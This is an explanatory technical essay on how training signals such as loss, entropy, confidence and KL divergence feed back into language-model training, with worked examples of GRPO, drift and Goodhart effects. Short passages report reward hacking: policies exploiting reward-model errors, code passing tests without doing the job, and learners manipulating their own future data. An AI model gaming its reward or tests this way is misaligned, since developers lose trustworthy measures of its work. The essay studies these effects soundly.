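# Feedback between a model's own diagnostics and the training they steer

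## How a model's own measurements steer its training

Training changes a language model's internal weights in many small steps. At each step, a training program shows the model some text or has it write some, then works out how much to change each weight and makes the changes. The program also measures how well the model predicts text, how spread out its predictions are, and how often its answers are right. Developers often use these measurements to control what happens next in training. For example, the program may drop a problem that the model already solves every time, or make smaller changes to the weights once the prediction error stops falling. A steering signal is a number computed from a model during training and used to control some part of that same training.

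Using a model's own measurements to steer its training creates a feedback loop. Each measurement influences the next update, which changes the model and so produces a different measurement. A measurement can therefore change, go out of date or come to mean something else, partly because of decisions based on earlier measurements.

### Loss, perplexity, entropy and confidence

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model allows only three continuations: "mat" with probability 0.7, "sofa" with 0.2 and "roof" with 0.1.

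The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1, the loss is 0.36 when the text continues with "mat", 1.61 with "sofa" and 2.30 with "roof". The loss on a longer text is the average over its tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. If the model gives these probabilities at ten positions, and the text has "mat" at seven of them, "sofa" at two and "roof" at one, the loss is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.2, about the uncertainty of an even choice among 2.2 tokens. With the same model, a text that has "mat" four times and the other two words three times each has a loss of 1.32 and a perplexity of 3.7.

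Entropy is the average loss on tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, so computing it requires no reference text. For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An even split among the three tokens would give the maximum, 1.10 nats, and complete certainty would give 0. Training programs usually report the average entropy over all positions in the model's responses.

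The method of measurement affects these readings too. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* tests GPT-2, which can take in 1,024 tokens at a time. Cutting a test text into separate blocks of that length gives a perplexity of 19.44. Letting the blocks overlap by half, so that most tokens have more text before them, gives 16.44 for the same model and text. How the text is split into tokens also changes perplexity. If a developer changes either one during a run, perplexity will jump for reasons unrelated to learning.

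Confidence is the probability a model gives its own answer, which in the example is 0.7 for "mat". For an answer many tokens long, a program can combine the token probabilities, draw several answers and count how many agree, or ask the model to state a percentage. These methods can rank answers differently. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with less human input, distinguishes the average loss on the answer a model produced from the entropy of the distributions it drew from. If the model picks "roof", the answer has a loss of 2.30 and the distribution has an entropy of 0.80. Neither figure is a probability of being correct, and each is linked to correctness only so far as the model is well calibrated, meaning that about seven in ten of the answers it holds with confidence 0.7 are right.

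### Two ways to train

In supervised fine-tuning, the program gives the model a prompt and a response that somebody has written or selected. It computes the loss only on the response's tokens and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the example response says "sofa", the update raises the probability of "sofa" from 0.2 and lowers the probabilities of the other two words.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the example response. The model writes its own, and the program adjusts the weights according to how well each one scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after the initial phase, defines the policy as the model's probability distribution over the responses it may give to a prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the current policy for use in training. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO,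 runs through these steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy and sample a group of rollouts from it for the same prompt, say four answers to one mathematics problem.
2. Score each rollout. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the answer and gives, for instance, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Turn the scores into advantages. An advantage is how much better a rollout scored than a baseline, usually the average of the other rollouts for the same prompt.
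4. Update the weights so that tokens from rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and tokens from rollouts with negative advantages less so.

Suppose one of the four answers is right, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. The right answer then has an advantage of 1, and each wrong answer has −1/3. GRPO instead subtracts the average of the whole group, here 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.5, which gives 1.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. The algorithm also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio in the direction the advantage favours, that token contributes nothing more to the update. Lambert notes that programs commonly take one to four steps on a batch before they sample again, so from the second step on they are learning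 from rollouts of a slightly older policy.

Even here, where an outside program checks the answers, there is a feedback loop, because the model's success rate on a problem (the share of its sampled answers that are correct) determines how much it can learn from that problem. If three of the four answers are right, each right one gets an advantage of only 0.5, so the same correct answer counts for less as the model improves. When all four get the same score, the standard deviation is zero, and *iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026), a two-stage variant of the algorithm, sets every advantage to zero.

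### Reward models and the KL penalty

For the many tasks whose answers no program can check, developers train a reward model to score responses in place of a human. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to assign scores whose difference predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response over the other. If one response scores 2 and the other 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent, and it would be the same if the scores were 12 and 11.

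Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained only to raise the reward model's score may learn to exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers therefore usually penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, often a copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the policy gives three continuations probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reference model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085 nats. The training program multiplies this by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty has become less common with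 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and Lambert reports that many reasoning setups omit it.

### The loop in four steps

With these parts in place, the loop is easy to state:

1. Measure the current model.
2. Decide, from the measurement, how to train next.
3. Update the model accordingly.
4. Measure again, now on a model that the decision has helped to shape.

*ECG-RSI* (2026), a system for training models to interpret electrocardiograms, follows this pattern closely. In each round, the system diagnoses the model's errors, plans new training examples to address its weaknesses, builds and checks them, and trains the model on them. It uses separate datasets for diagnosing errors, choosing between models, and the final evaluation.

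What the decision in the second step controls varies from system to system. It may set:

- The reward. Yang and colleagues describe EM-RL, which gives a higher reward to responses with lower entropy. The model's own certainty takes the place of a correctness check.
- The choice of examples. A program can keep the problems where the model fails, or the answers it is surest of. The latter has risks: *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a study of models trained repeatedly on their own answers, found that selecting data by confidence made overconfidence worse, though only in a test with a single random seed.
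- How much a piece of feedback counts. In *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026), one model writes questions, vets them, answers them and judges the answers. The more confident it is in a judgment, the more that judgment influences training.
- The learning rate, which is the size of the step that each update takes.
- The strength of a penalty. A program can raise β when the measured divergence from the reference model grows too large, and lower it when the divergence is small. This makes it a simple controller.
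- The stopping time. DeepSeek ran the main reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model "until convergence", in the phrase Lambert quotes, judging by a range of benchmarks.

### Watching a signal and steering by it

Researchers can monitor a measurement during training, use it to steer the training, or both. Lambert notes that researchers follow the KL divergence closely during a run because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. When a program subtracts the KL divergence from the reward, that measurement also steers training, and the model learns to keep the divergence small. Hatamizadeh and colleagues only monitor entropy. They report that their method delays entropy collapse, but no step of the algorithm takes entropy as an input.

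The difference matters because optimizing against a measurement can make it less reliable. Lambert connects this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model's scores to train the policy and the other's only to track its progress. At first the policy improved by both measures, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Both models had learned from the same kind of data, so the scores probably diverged because the policy had trained against only one of them, rather than because the models were meant to measure different things.

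The line between monitoring training and steering it is less sharp in practice than in the definition. A developer who checks a chart of entropy every morning and restarts the run when entropy falls too low completes the feedback loop by hand. So does one who compares twenty finished runs and keeps the settings that gave the best curve. The feedback is slower than with an automatic rule, but the chart still affects which models are kept.

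### Signals from the model and signals from outside

The source of the evidence behind a signal also matters. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules that training the model does not alter. A majority vote among the model's own answers, however, depends on the model being trained. If five of eight rollouts answer 12 and three answer 15, a program that rewards the majority will reward 12, even if the correct answer is 15. The update then makes 12 more common, and the next vote is likely to favour it by a wider margin.

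Outside checkers also have faults. In their survey, Yang and colleagues point out that Lean's acceptance of a proof does not show that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and that a timeout does not refute the proof. Tests for computer code can miss errors, and a policy can learn to write programs that pass the tests without doing the job. Yang and colleagues still consider this kind of evidence stronger than confidence or agreement, because it does not come from the policy's own distribution. I think the practical difference is that a gap in a test suite stays the same until someone fixes it, whereas a mistaken majority can grow with every update.

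Many signals depend on both the model and something outside it. A success rate depends on the answers the model gives and on an outside judgment of each one. The loss on a held-out text depends on the text's fixed words and on the probabilities the model assigns to them, which change at every update.

### A loop worked by hand

One of the oldest steering rules cuts the learning rate when the loss stops falling. PyTorch's *ReduceLROnPlateau*, a standard tool for this, records the best loss so far. If the loss doesn't improve on it for a set number of passes through the data, the tool multiplies the learning rate by a set factor.

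A model with a single weight can show the feedback. The loss is the weight's distance from zero, and each update moves the weight towards zero by exactly the learning rate, even if that overshoots. The weight starts at 1 and the learning rate at 0.3. A rule halves the learning rate after two loss readings in a row that are no lower than the lowest so far.

| Update | Learning rate | Weight afterwards | Loss | Decision |
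|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | keep |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | keep |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | keep |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | keep |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | halve |
| 6 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | keep |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | keep |
| 8 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | halve |

From the third update on, the weight jumps back and forth across zero. Without a cut in the learning rate, the loss would alternate between 0.2 and 0.1 forever. The loss is 0.05 at update 6 only because the rule cut the learning rate at update 5, and the new plateau that follows reflects the new rate. Each halving lowers the level where the loss plateaus, so the rule works as intended.

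If the weight starts at 1 again, but with a learning rate of 0.02 and a rule that ignores any improvement smaller than 0.1, the first two loss readings are 0.98 and 0.96. Neither improves on 1 by at least 0.1, so the rule halves the rate to 0.01. The next two readings are 0.95 and 0.94, and the rule halves the rate again. The steps shrink so fast that the loss never gets below 0.92. Each cut slows the improvement, which makes the next readings look more like a plateau and triggers another cut. If the rule had left the rate at 0.02, the weight would have reached zero in 50 updates.

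The danger is smaller than the second set of numbers suggests. By default, PyTorch counts any improvement of more than one part in ten thousand and waits ten passes before cutting the learning rate, and users can set a minimum rate. But the loss readings were exact in both runs, so a better measurement would not have helped. The rule responded the same way in both runs, even though the loss stalled in the first because the steps were too long and in the second because they were too short.

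## Three ways a training signal can drift

When a training signal's readings change, or stop being useful, developers often say that it has drifted. The word covers three different things:

- Real change. The model has changed, and an accurate reading reflects it. If a model's responses grow more alike and its measured entropy falls, the measurement is working, and the developer only has to decide whether the change is welcome.
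- Staleness. The program relies on a stored reading, and the current model would give a different one. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, ordered mathematics problems by success rates measured before training. Late in the run, the next 500 problems had a stored average of 0.40, but the current model solved them at a rate of 0.56.
- Loss of validity. The reading is accurate and fresh, but it no longer tracks what the developer uses it to stand for. A program can count correctly that seven of eight answers agree when all seven are wrong.

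These often occur together, since a real change in the model makes stored readings stale. A reading's validity also depends on what it is used for. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that the variety of a model's responses rose and fell with their entropy during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. However, the model's entropy on a prompt's text was almost uncorrelated with how often it answered that prompt correctly (0.07). A fall in entropy can therefore be good evidence that responses have become less varied but poor evidence about accuracy.

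### Splitting a change into two parts

A signal depends on the model and on the data used to compute it, so it can be written as s(model, data). *No Free Lunch* (2025), a study of training on a model's own feedback, defines entropy in this way, as a function of a policy and a dataset. When both have changed, the total change, s(new model, new data) − s(old model, old data), is the sum of two parts:

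- Model part = s(new model, old data) − s(old model, old data)
- Data part = s(new model, new data) − s(new model, old data)

The sum is exact for any signal because s(new model, old data) is added once and subtracted once. Computing the sum takes one extra measurement, of the new model on saved old data.

Suppose a program measures entropy in two ways (the numbers in this example are invented). It first averages entropy over the text of 100 fixed prompts, and the average falls from 1.50 to 1.40 nats. The text is the same both times, so the data part of the change is zero and the model part is −0.10 nats.

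The program also averages entropy over the model's own rollouts, as *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) does. The rollouts contain routine tokens, such as a copied digit, and choice points, where the model picks an approach. Routine tokens make up 80 percent of the old rollouts and 90 percent of the new ones.

| | Entropy at routine tokens | Entropy at choice points | Average on old rollouts | Average on new rollouts |
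|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| New model | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The program's chart shows entropy falling from 0.30 to 0.13. The model part is 0.21 − 0.30 = −0.09, because the new model is more certain at the same positions. The data part is 0.13 − 0.21 = −0.08, almost half of the fall, because the new model writes different rollouts with fewer choice points.

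Changing the data first and the model second gives a data part of −0.10 and a model part of −0.07. The split depends on the order because the new model's greater certainty at choice points matters less when there are fewer of them. Anyone who reports such a split should therefore give the order. Demographers and economists have long used similar methods to compare populations, for example to study pay gaps. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two best-known methods give the same result only in special circumstances.

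Even when the prompts are fixed, the data can still change if the program samples new answers to them. Jin and colleagues measured entropy on prompts and on responses, and it fell on both. The fall on prompts, which comes only from changes in the model, was larger for competition mathematics, the subject of the training, than for general instructions.

As with perplexity, the measurement settings have to stay the same. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 15,470 problems that one model did not always solve and tested a second model on them. Changing only the model moved 32.3 percent of the problems between the groups "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". With the model unchanged, lowering the limit on response length also made the same problems look much harder.

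For some signals, real progress shows up in the data part. Suppose a model grades its own answers and the average grade rises from 6 to 8 out of 10. If the new model gives the old answers 7.5, then 1.5 points of the rise come from more lenient grading and 0.5 from better answers. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, although interviews suggested that it had helped. The researchers suspected that people's standards had changed, and proposed asking them after the programme to rate their earlier selves again. That second rating corresponds to s(new model, old data).

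### Data that the model changes itself

The data part does not show why the data changed, and the cause may lie entirely outside training. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) considers a model trained on data from West Virginia and used in Maryland. The model stays fixed, and the method separates how much of the change in its loss comes from a different mix of inputs and how much from a different relationship between inputs and outcomes. Such outside drift may do no harm, since many shifts leave a model's performance unchanged and some improve it (*Why did the Model Fail?*, 2022).

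*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can drive away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict, which raises its accuracy even though it has become no better at predicting any particular reader. It can also change what the remaining readers like. By contrast, a crash predictor trained in summer will get data from snowy roads in winter whatever it predicts, so that shift is not auto-induced.

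Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be desirable. When a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen. The number of warnings that end in a crash would be a poor measure of the alarm, because it falls as the alarm gets more useful.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own rollouts causes this kind of shift by design, since every update changes the text that the next update learns from. In the entropy example, if the prompts and settings stay the same, the whole data part is auto-induced apart from sampling noise. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) applies the idea to reward models trained alongside a policy, where features that the reward model overrates spread through the feedback data and those it underrates disappear.

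Krueger and colleagues tested when a learner will exploit such a shift to improve its score. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step, which lowers the later loss. Learners almost never did this under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made less accurate predictions now to get a lower loss later, although the loss function had not changed.

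Rotating the learners among copies of the environment meant that each one passed the benefits of its actions to the next. This brought the behaviour down to near its ordinary level in the tests. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further.

These environments are far simpler than language-model training, but a developer who compares twenty runs and keeps the one with the best curve is also selecting on results. If some runs improved their curves by making their own data easier, the developer would be more likely to keep one of them, even if no single update rewarded that behaviour.

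### Overfitting and Goodhart's law

A model overfits when it improves on its training examples without improving as much on new examples of the same kind. When Jin and colleagues made more updates on each batch of rollouts, training rewards rose, but average accuracy on mathematics tests rose by less than one percentage point. The share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell. Held-out problems are enough to reveal overfitting, but they do not rule out a loss of validity, because a model can be just as overconfident on problems it has never seen.

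*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as one instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 in an article on monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. That makes it one cause of lost validity. A signal that nobody optimizes can also lose its validity, as a side effect of training for something else. They describe four mechanisms:

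- Regressional: choosing the highest or lowest scores also selects for noise. Imagine 10,000 problems that a model solves exactly half the time, with eight sampled answers to each. By chance, about 350 of them will get at most one correct answer. If a program picks these as the hardest and measures them again, their average success rate will jump to about one half, although the model has not changed.
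- Extremal: optimization moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits.
- Causal: acting on the measure changes the relationship. Building many windmills in a windy place can slow the wind there. Similarly, an update that sharpens all of a model's token probabilities raises its confidence without changing which token it ranks first.
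- Adversarial: somebody with other goals exploits the measure, as in the story, perhaps untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Training signals can fail without any such person.

How much harm optimization does depends on the errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law* models a proxy as the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the effect is very weak. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the best-scoring cases. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) defines a case in which the proxy stays informative under optimization and the goal reaches its maximum.

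*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage as the fall in true reward from its peak to its value once the policy has fully optimized the proxy. If the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the fall is 0.2. Researchers need to know the true reward to compute this, but developers usually use a proxy because the true reward is hard to measure.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a program trains on the examples with the lowest loss, and the average loss per batch falls from 2.0 to 1.5 (again, invented numbers). On the old batch, the new model has a loss of 1.9, so the model part is −0.1 and the data part is −0.4. The reading of 1.5 is accurate and fresh for the current batch, but the fall overstates how much the model has learned, because four fifths of it comes from choosing easier examples. The shift is auto-induced, because the model's own losses determined the choice.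 A program that picks the hardest examples could make the loss rise while the model improves, and a rule that cuts the learning rate when the loss stops falling would then cut it needlessly.

Confidence that rises together with accuracy is harder to classify. Take a model whose accuracy rises from 50 to 70 percent while its average confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.90:

| | Accuracy | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Average confidence |
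|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Accuracy really does improve over the run, and confidence rises with it. But the model now overestimates its accuracy by 20 points instead of 10, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers has halved, so confidence is less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

Jin and colleagues found a similar effect in practice, where reinforcement learning raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) reports that early in training, when accuracy climbs quickly, wrong responses have higher entropy than right ones, but their entropy falls much faster. That fits with a narrowing gap, although entropy and the probability of an answer are different measurements.

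### Checks and their limits

| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Measure again with the current model | Staleness | Whether the fresh reading is valid |
| Keep a fixed probe set | Real change in the model, with the data held still | What happens on other data, including new rollouts |
| Keep a frozen model for comparison | Change in the data | Whether training or the outside world caused it |
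| Compare with outside labels | Loss of validity | Whether the labels are right, or why the signal failed |

A new measurement differs from a stored one partly by chance. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several estimates of problem difficulty with the current model's failure rate. The existing methods were off by more than 0.25 on average, but the fresh failure rate also had an error of about 0.17, so a single new measurement cannot establish that a particular problem has become easier. Two of the methods, one based on entropy and one that asked the model to judge difficulty, used the model itself as it trained and still overestimated the difficulty of easy problems, so repeating those measurements would not have corrected the error.

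A probe set is a fixed collection of examples that the program measures repeatedly. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through a run and saw the average success rate rise from 0.66 to 0.80. These problems came from the training data, so the rise does not show how much the model had improved on unseen ones. In a different experiment, they set aside groups of 128 problems and used them to decide when to move on to harder material, so these probe sets also steered the training. The program counted any gain above 0.0107 as an improvement, but with eight answers per problem and success rates near one half, each reading has a standard error of about 0.015 from chance alone. Some of the models it kept may therefore have scored higher only by chance.

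A frozen copy of the old model provides the reverse check, because its weights stay the same and only the data change. In the entropy example, the reading would be 0.30 on the old rollouts and 0.20 on the new ones. To look for the cause, a developer can also let the frozen copy generate and select its own data through the same program. If the shift also appears there, it probably comes from outside. Krueger and colleagues used a related comparison in their news simulation, running 20 trials with and without population-based training from matching random seeds.

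Outside labels test validity most directly, but they have to cover what the model does now. Casper and colleagues warn that over-optimization of a reward model is hard to detect without labelled examples from the regions the policy is exploring. Labels collected before training may cover none of those regions. Casper and colleagues also note that when human approval is both the training signal and the evaluation, failures in the two will be correlated. If people prefer confident wrong answers during training, similar people may well prefer them again during evaluation.

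## Why reinforcement learning moves the entropy it is monitored by

In reinforcement learning, updates change the model's entropy even when the program only monitors it. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) lists entropy among the signals that developers watch most closely, and notes that the model stops trying new approaches if entropy collapses and that its responses degrade if entropy explodes. Whether entropy rises or falls depends on how probable the rewarded tokens already were and on how the program sampled them. For a single token, a short calculation gives the direction and approximate size of the change.

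### The effect of one token

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each token. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Raising one token's logit therefore lowers every other token's probability, in proportion to its current value.

Suppose the program samples a token a with probability p(a), gives it advantage A, and takes a step of size η. The update raises that token's logit by ηA(1 − p(a)) and lowers the logit of every other token v by ηA·p(v). If A is negative, these changes reverse.

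The effect on the entropy H follows in two steps:

1. If the logit of token v rises by a small amount ε, its probability rises by ε·p(v)(1 − p(v)), and the probability of every other token w falls by ε·p(v)p(w). Putting these changes into the formula for entropy and keeping only the terms proportional to ε gives a change of −ε·u(v), where u(v) = p(v)(ln p(v) + H).
2. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives ΔH ≈ −ηA(u(a) − ū), where ū is the average of u over the model's own probabilities.

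The bracketed term, u(a) − ū, is the token's entropy term. It depends only on the token and the current probabilities, so the advantage sets the sign and scale of the change without affecting the term itself. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the same factorization.

For the three continuations of "The cat sat on the", H is 0.80 and ū is 0.171:

| Token | Probability | u | Entropy term | Effect of a reward |
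|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.7 | 0.312 | 0.141 | Entropy falls |
| sofa | 0.2 | −0.162 | −0.332 | Entropy rises |
| roof | 0.1 | −0.150 | −0.321 | Entropy rises |

The formula is a first-order approximation that ignores effects proportional to the square of the step, so it is accurate for small steps. With an advantage of 1 and a step size of 0.1, rewarding "mat" changes the probabilities to 0.710, 0.193 and 0.097. Entropy falls from 0.802 to 0.788, matching the predicted fall of 0.014. Rewarding "roof" raises entropy by 0.032, also as predicted. Penalizing either word when it is wrong has the opposite effect, so a penalty on "mat" raises entropy.

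### The covariance rule

If the program samples from the model's own probabilities and gives every token the same advantage, the three effects cancel on average, because 0.7 × 0.141 − 0.2 × 0.332 − 0.1 × 0.321 ≈ 0. To first order, entropy then changes only because some tokens have higher advantages than others.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) approximates the change in entropy as −Cov(ln p, Δz), where p is a token's probability, Δz is the change in its logit, and the covariance weights tokens by their probabilities. When logits rise mainly for tokens that were already probable, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, tokens with higher advantages get larger logit increases, so the advantages determine whether the covariance is positive or negative.

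Suppose the right token earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0. Averaged over the model's own samples, one update changes entropy by −0.099η if "mat" is right, +0.066η if "sofa" is right and +0.032η if "roof" is right. If the model is well calibrated over many such positions, "mat" is right at 70 percent of them, "sofa" at 20 and "roof" at 10. The average change is then −0.052η, so training on these rewards lowers entropy because the model's first choice is usually right. Entropy would stop falling only if "mat" were right at fewer than about 36 percent of the positions, assuming "sofa" was still right twice as often as "roof".

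Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was high early in training, which they take as a sign that the model's confidence was well calibrated, and then declined but stayed mostly positive. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Entropy fell close to zero every time. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps.

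Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve, accuracy = b − a·exp(H), where H is the policy's entropy and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.6, for example, accuracy would be 0.38 at an entropy of 0.80 and could never exceed 0.50, its value at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. They conclude that the policy gains reward by reducing its entropy and stops improving once no entropy is left.

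Two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, limit the updates on tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov drops the updates for a small random selection of these tokens, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to the tokens with the largest contributions. The *Recipe* documentation for this work in verl, an open-source training library, reports average accuracy gains over GRPO of 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

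A slower fall in entropy can also accompany better results. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared GRPO with iGRPO, which shows the model its own best draft before it answers again. Entropy started at 2.45 nats in both runs. With GRPO, it fell to 0.60 after 10 percent of training and 0.42 after 30 percent, then stayed flat. With iGRPO, it was 0.80 after 15 percent, 0.48 after 30 percent and 0.44 at the end. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 69.9 percent with iGRPO and 68.3 percent with GRPO. Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit the improvement to extra exploration in mid-training, but the two methods also trained on different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of entropy.

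### When the sampler and the learner differ

The cancellation behind the covariance rule requires the program to sample from the same probabilities it uses to compute the update. To avoid odd tokens, many programs sample only from the k most probable ones (top-k), or from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p). But the learner, the copy of the model being trained, still uses the full distribution.

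If sampling is limited to the top two tokens, the program draws "mat" with probability 7/9, "sofa" with probability 2/9 and never draws "roof". The average entropy term over these draws is 7/9 × 0.141 − 2/9 × 0.332, or about 0.036, instead of zero. Giving every sampled token an advantage of 1 therefore lowers entropy by 0.036η on average, because the update moves probability from "roof" to the two tokens the sampler can pick. Giving every sampled token an advantage of −1 raises entropy by the same amount.

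Wang and colleagues call this average the sharpness gap and prove that its sign depends only on the type of sampler. The gap is positive for samplers that are sharper than the policy, meaning they give more weight to probable tokens than the policy does. These include top-k, top-p and sampling at temperatures below 1 (the temperature divides the logits before sampling). The gap is negative for samplers that are flatter than the policy, such as sampling at temperatures above 1. Their sign law therefore states that a uniform positive advantage lowers entropy under a sharper sampler and raises it under a flatter one, while a uniform negative advantage has the opposite effects.

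GRPO can produce a uniform advantage even though its advantages add up to zero within each group, because many programs average the loss over tokens, which gives long responses more weight. The net advantage, which is the average advantage per token, is therefore the quantity that matters.

Take a group with two right answers and one wrong answer of 100 tokens each, plus a fourth response that the program cut off at 300 tokens. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Programs commonly treat the cut-off response in one of two ways:

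- Failing it means training on it like any other wrong answer. The net advantage is (50 + 50 − 50 − 150)/600, or −0.17.
- Masking it means leaving it out of the loss, although its reward of 0 still counts in the group's average. The net advantage is (50 + 50 − 50)/300, or +0.17.

With truncated sampling (such as top-k or top-p), failing a cut-off response therefore raises entropy, while masking it lowers entropy. If the program dropped the cut-off response before computing the average reward, the net advantage in this group would be zero.

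Wang and colleagues tested this on the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B, using mathematics problems and a sampler limited to the top 20 tokens and then to 95 percent of the probability. Masking gave a net advantage of about +0.30 and lowered entropy, while failing gave about −0.08 and raised it. The two entropy trends differed by about 0.021 nats per step, but the difference almost vanished under exact sampling, which draws from the full distribution. At a temperature of 1.2, which flattens the distribution, masking raised entropy and failing lowered it in all three repeats. When the researchers changed only the net advantage, the entropy trend changed in proportion under truncated sampling but did not change measurably under exact sampling.

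### Why the push grows

The size of the gap depends on the policy, which the push changes. In the example with the top two tokens, the gap grows as the distribution flattens:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.019 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.044 |

A negative net advantage raises entropy, giving more probability to the tokens the sampler excludes. This widens the gap and makes the next increase in entropy larger. A positive net advantage lowers entropy and narrows the gap, so its effect weakens. Wang and colleagues solve a simplified model of top-k sampling in which the top tokens are all equally likely, as are the tail tokens. The tail's share of probability, x, changes at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x), so the rate almost quadruples when x doubles from 0.03 to 0.06. A negative net advantage raises x to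 an even split between top and tail in a finite time, whereas a positive one lowers x more and more slowly.

Entropy rises even when the net advantage is zero, because negative advantages apply to larger gaps than positive ones do. Wrong answers tend to include positions where the model is less certain, and the gap is larger there.

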